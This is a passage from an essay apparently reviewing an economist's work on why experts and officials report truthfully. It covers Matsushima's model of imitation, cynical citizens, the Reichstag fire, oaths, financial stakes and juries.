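Honest motives alone may not be enough either. Strulovici mentions a 1998 model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which experts want only what is best for society, yet there is always an equilibrium that leads to a bad decision. If each expert also wants others to follow her recommendation, only the good equilibrium remains.

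### When a few people tip the rest

Some people are not just indifferent to the truth but want to mislead. *Social interaction and epistemology in information elicitation* (Matsushima, 2022) adds such people to the model. In this version, a few people are always honest, a few are always dishonest, and the neutral majority adopts whichever behaviour it meets more often.

What happens to the majority depends on who meets whom. Suppose there are five groups of officials in a row, and each deals only with its neighbours. Group 1 always lies and group 5 is always honest. Groups 1 and 2 meet twice a week, groups 2 and 3 three times, groups 3 and 4 four times, and groups 4 and 5 once.

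1. Group 2 copies the liars next to it, and group 4 copies the honest group next to it.
2. Group 3 now has four meetings a week with honest people and three with dishonest ones, so it becomes honest.
3. Group 2 now has three meetings with honest people and two with liars, so it changes sides.

All three neutral groups end up honest, although the committed liars attend twice as many meetings as the committed truth-tellers. If the two committed groups swap places, all the neutral groups end up dishonest, even though the committed truth-tellers are now the larger group. A few people can therefore make an institution honest or dishonest, and we can't predict which just by counting them.

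Matsushima then drops the imitation and assumes that neutral people care only about money. A planner asks both members of each pair the same question several times and fines them if their answers differ. He proves that the planner can be sure of getting the truth in exactly those societies where imitation would have made everyone honest. Neutral people now reason about whom they are likely to face instead of copying them, but the outcome still depends on the same pattern of contacts. The planner can set the fines without knowing that pattern, but she needs to know it to tell whether the answers are true, since the same fines produce lies in a dishonest society.

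### The cynical citizen

Strulovici calls a citizen *cynical* if he believes that none of the people who report on a fact care about the truth, and that they all know this about one another. If the evidence can run out, such a citizen is rational to ignore every official finding.

Most people are only partly cynical, and a report can make two such people disagree even if they agreed beforehand and neither makes a mistake. Suppose two citizens both think it 70 per cent likely that a politician took bribes. An inquiry then clears him. Both know that an honest inquiry is right 80 per cent of the time and that a dishonest one would clear him regardless. The first thinks the inquiry was 90 per cent likely to be honest, and the second thinks 10 per cent. The first should lower her estimate that he took bribes to 44 per cent, but the second should lower his only to 69 per cent.

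If the inquiry finds the politician guilty instead, the disagreement disappears. Both citizens should move to 90 per cent, because only an honest inquiry would have reported guilt. A finding that embarrasses its publishers can therefore convince a sceptical public when a reassuring one cannot. It does not convince a complete cynic, who never expected such a finding and cannot explain it.

Strulovici suggests that this is one way a loss of trust in institutions harms social cohesion. The reasoning is sound, but he offers no measurements, and people may also stay divided because they are loyal to a party or never read the inquiry's report. Cynicism can also be self-fulfilling, because officials have less reason to do their work properly if they know that nobody will believe an honest check on it. But the cynic has no good excuse for ignoring evidence that he or his opponents can re-examine,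 such as a published data file.

### One man's word about the Reichstag fire

The fire in the German parliament is Strulovici's main historical example. The Nazis, who had lost seats in the previous election, blamed the fire on communists and used it to obtain an emergency decree and, after new elections in March 1933, a governing majority. By his account, historians long ago rejected the communist story and then mostly accepted Fritz Tobias's argument, in *Der Spiegel* articles of 1959 and 1960, that Marinus van der Lubbe had acted alone. In 2001 Alexander Bahar and Wilfried Kugel concluded from Gestapo archives that a group of SA men had set the fire. In 2014 Benjamin Hett used recent science to argue that one person could not have done it.

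Strulovici, an economist, finds Hett convincing, but historians still disagree on the question, and Strulovici's summary makes the lone-arsonist view sound more thoroughly abandoned than it is. He also quotes a 2016 review of Hett's book by Richard Lutjens, who thought that people with a stake in the matter had "fragmented the truth beyond recovery".

For Strulovici, the strongest case against the Nazis depends on an affidavit that Tobias hid, in which the former SA man Hans-Martin Lennings described taking van der Lubbe to the building when it was already burning. If this account is true, van der Lubbe did not start the fire, though the account does not by itself establish who did. Strulovici sees no obvious motive for Lennings to invent the story and suggests that he may have wanted to set the record straight, which would make him an ethical witness. Tobias may have wanted to protect former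 Nazis. Lennings cannot be tested further, so how seriously a reader should take the affidavit depends on whether they think he was probably honest or suspect a hidden motive.

The case fits the theory less well in another respect. Several of these publications apparently changed readers' minds, which none would have done if readers had regarded every historian as indifferent to the truth. Hett's argument also draws on the science of how fires spread, which other researchers can check with new experiments, although they cannot examine the original fire.

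### Do oaths help?

Strulovici ends with ways to make people care about the truth, including education, better vetting and professional oaths such as the Hippocratic oath and the Journalist's Creed. An oath does not have to work on everyone, but Laboratory A has to believe that it works. If A believes that the oath raises Laboratory B's chance of being honest from 5 to 10 per cent, the fine that keeps A honest falls from 111c to 56c.

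He predicts that oaths will be more common where evidence is lacking, and notes that witnesses swear oaths in court while physicists do not in the laboratory. This contrast gives his prediction some support, but it has other explanations. Courts can prosecute a sworn witness for perjury, so the oath is partly a threat of punishment. That threat depends on someone later proving that the witness lied, which is difficult where evidence is lacking.

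The experimental evidence on oaths is limited and mixed. In one laboratory study, people who had taken an honesty oath told the truth more quickly and apparently with less deliberation, but those who still lied told lies almost as large as before, and in a more calculated way. There is more evidence on milder prompts. Gerlach and colleagues used a scale with news that everyone else had cheated at one end and ethical reminders at the other, and found that each step towards the reminders was associated with a share of liars about 18 percentage points lower. Most of the effect on dishonesty came from the advice task. Neither result shows that a laboratory under oath would keep paying, year after year, for a test it could safely skip.

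### Shares in the truth

A material stake in the outcome can replace concern for the truth. Suppose a laboratory owns part of a factory that will adopt the heat treatment for its alloy if the laboratory says "yes". The laboratory gains S if the factory makes the right choice. A test raises the chance of this from 1/2 to 2/3, so the laboratory will run one if S is at least 6c. This is the same as the minimum bonus needed when the truth comes out later, because the factory's profits reveal the truth.

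Strulovici sees this as an informational advantage of capitalism, which gives many people a financial interest in whether a product works. But he also notes that stronger rewards give people more to gain from breaking the system's rules, and breaches are often hidden facts that somebody has to report. Financial incentives are also unavailable for many of the most important questions, such as who set fire to a building in 1933, because nobody's income depends on the answer.

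A dislike of crime gives police investigators only a fragile incentive to report honestly. Strulovici considers a world in which people commit more crimes after investigators have wrongly accused or wrongly cleared them, so investigators who dislike crime want to get each case right. But a person's behaviour can depend on such private history only if he is otherwise exactly indifferent between committing a crime and not committing one. Slight personal differences in how much people gain from crime remove that indifference, just as small private preferences silence a witness.

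### Can ordinary people do the job?

His last suggestion is to let more people take part. A jury of ordinary citizens probably has interests closer to the public's than a career prosecutor does, because jurors have to live with the result. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would take some trouble to find the truth. If only 5 per cent of people would, a group of 12 still has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one. Where the verdict has to be unanimous, that person can at least block a careless verdict.

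Using a jury means giving up expertise, as Strulovici acknowledges. Twelve citizens can judge whether a witness contradicts herself, but they cannot analyse blood. They also did not see the crime, so they depend on the laboratory, the police and the lawyers for nearly everything they know about it. A jury protects a defendant from a judge who does not care whether he is guilty, but gives him much less protection from a laboratory that never ran the test.
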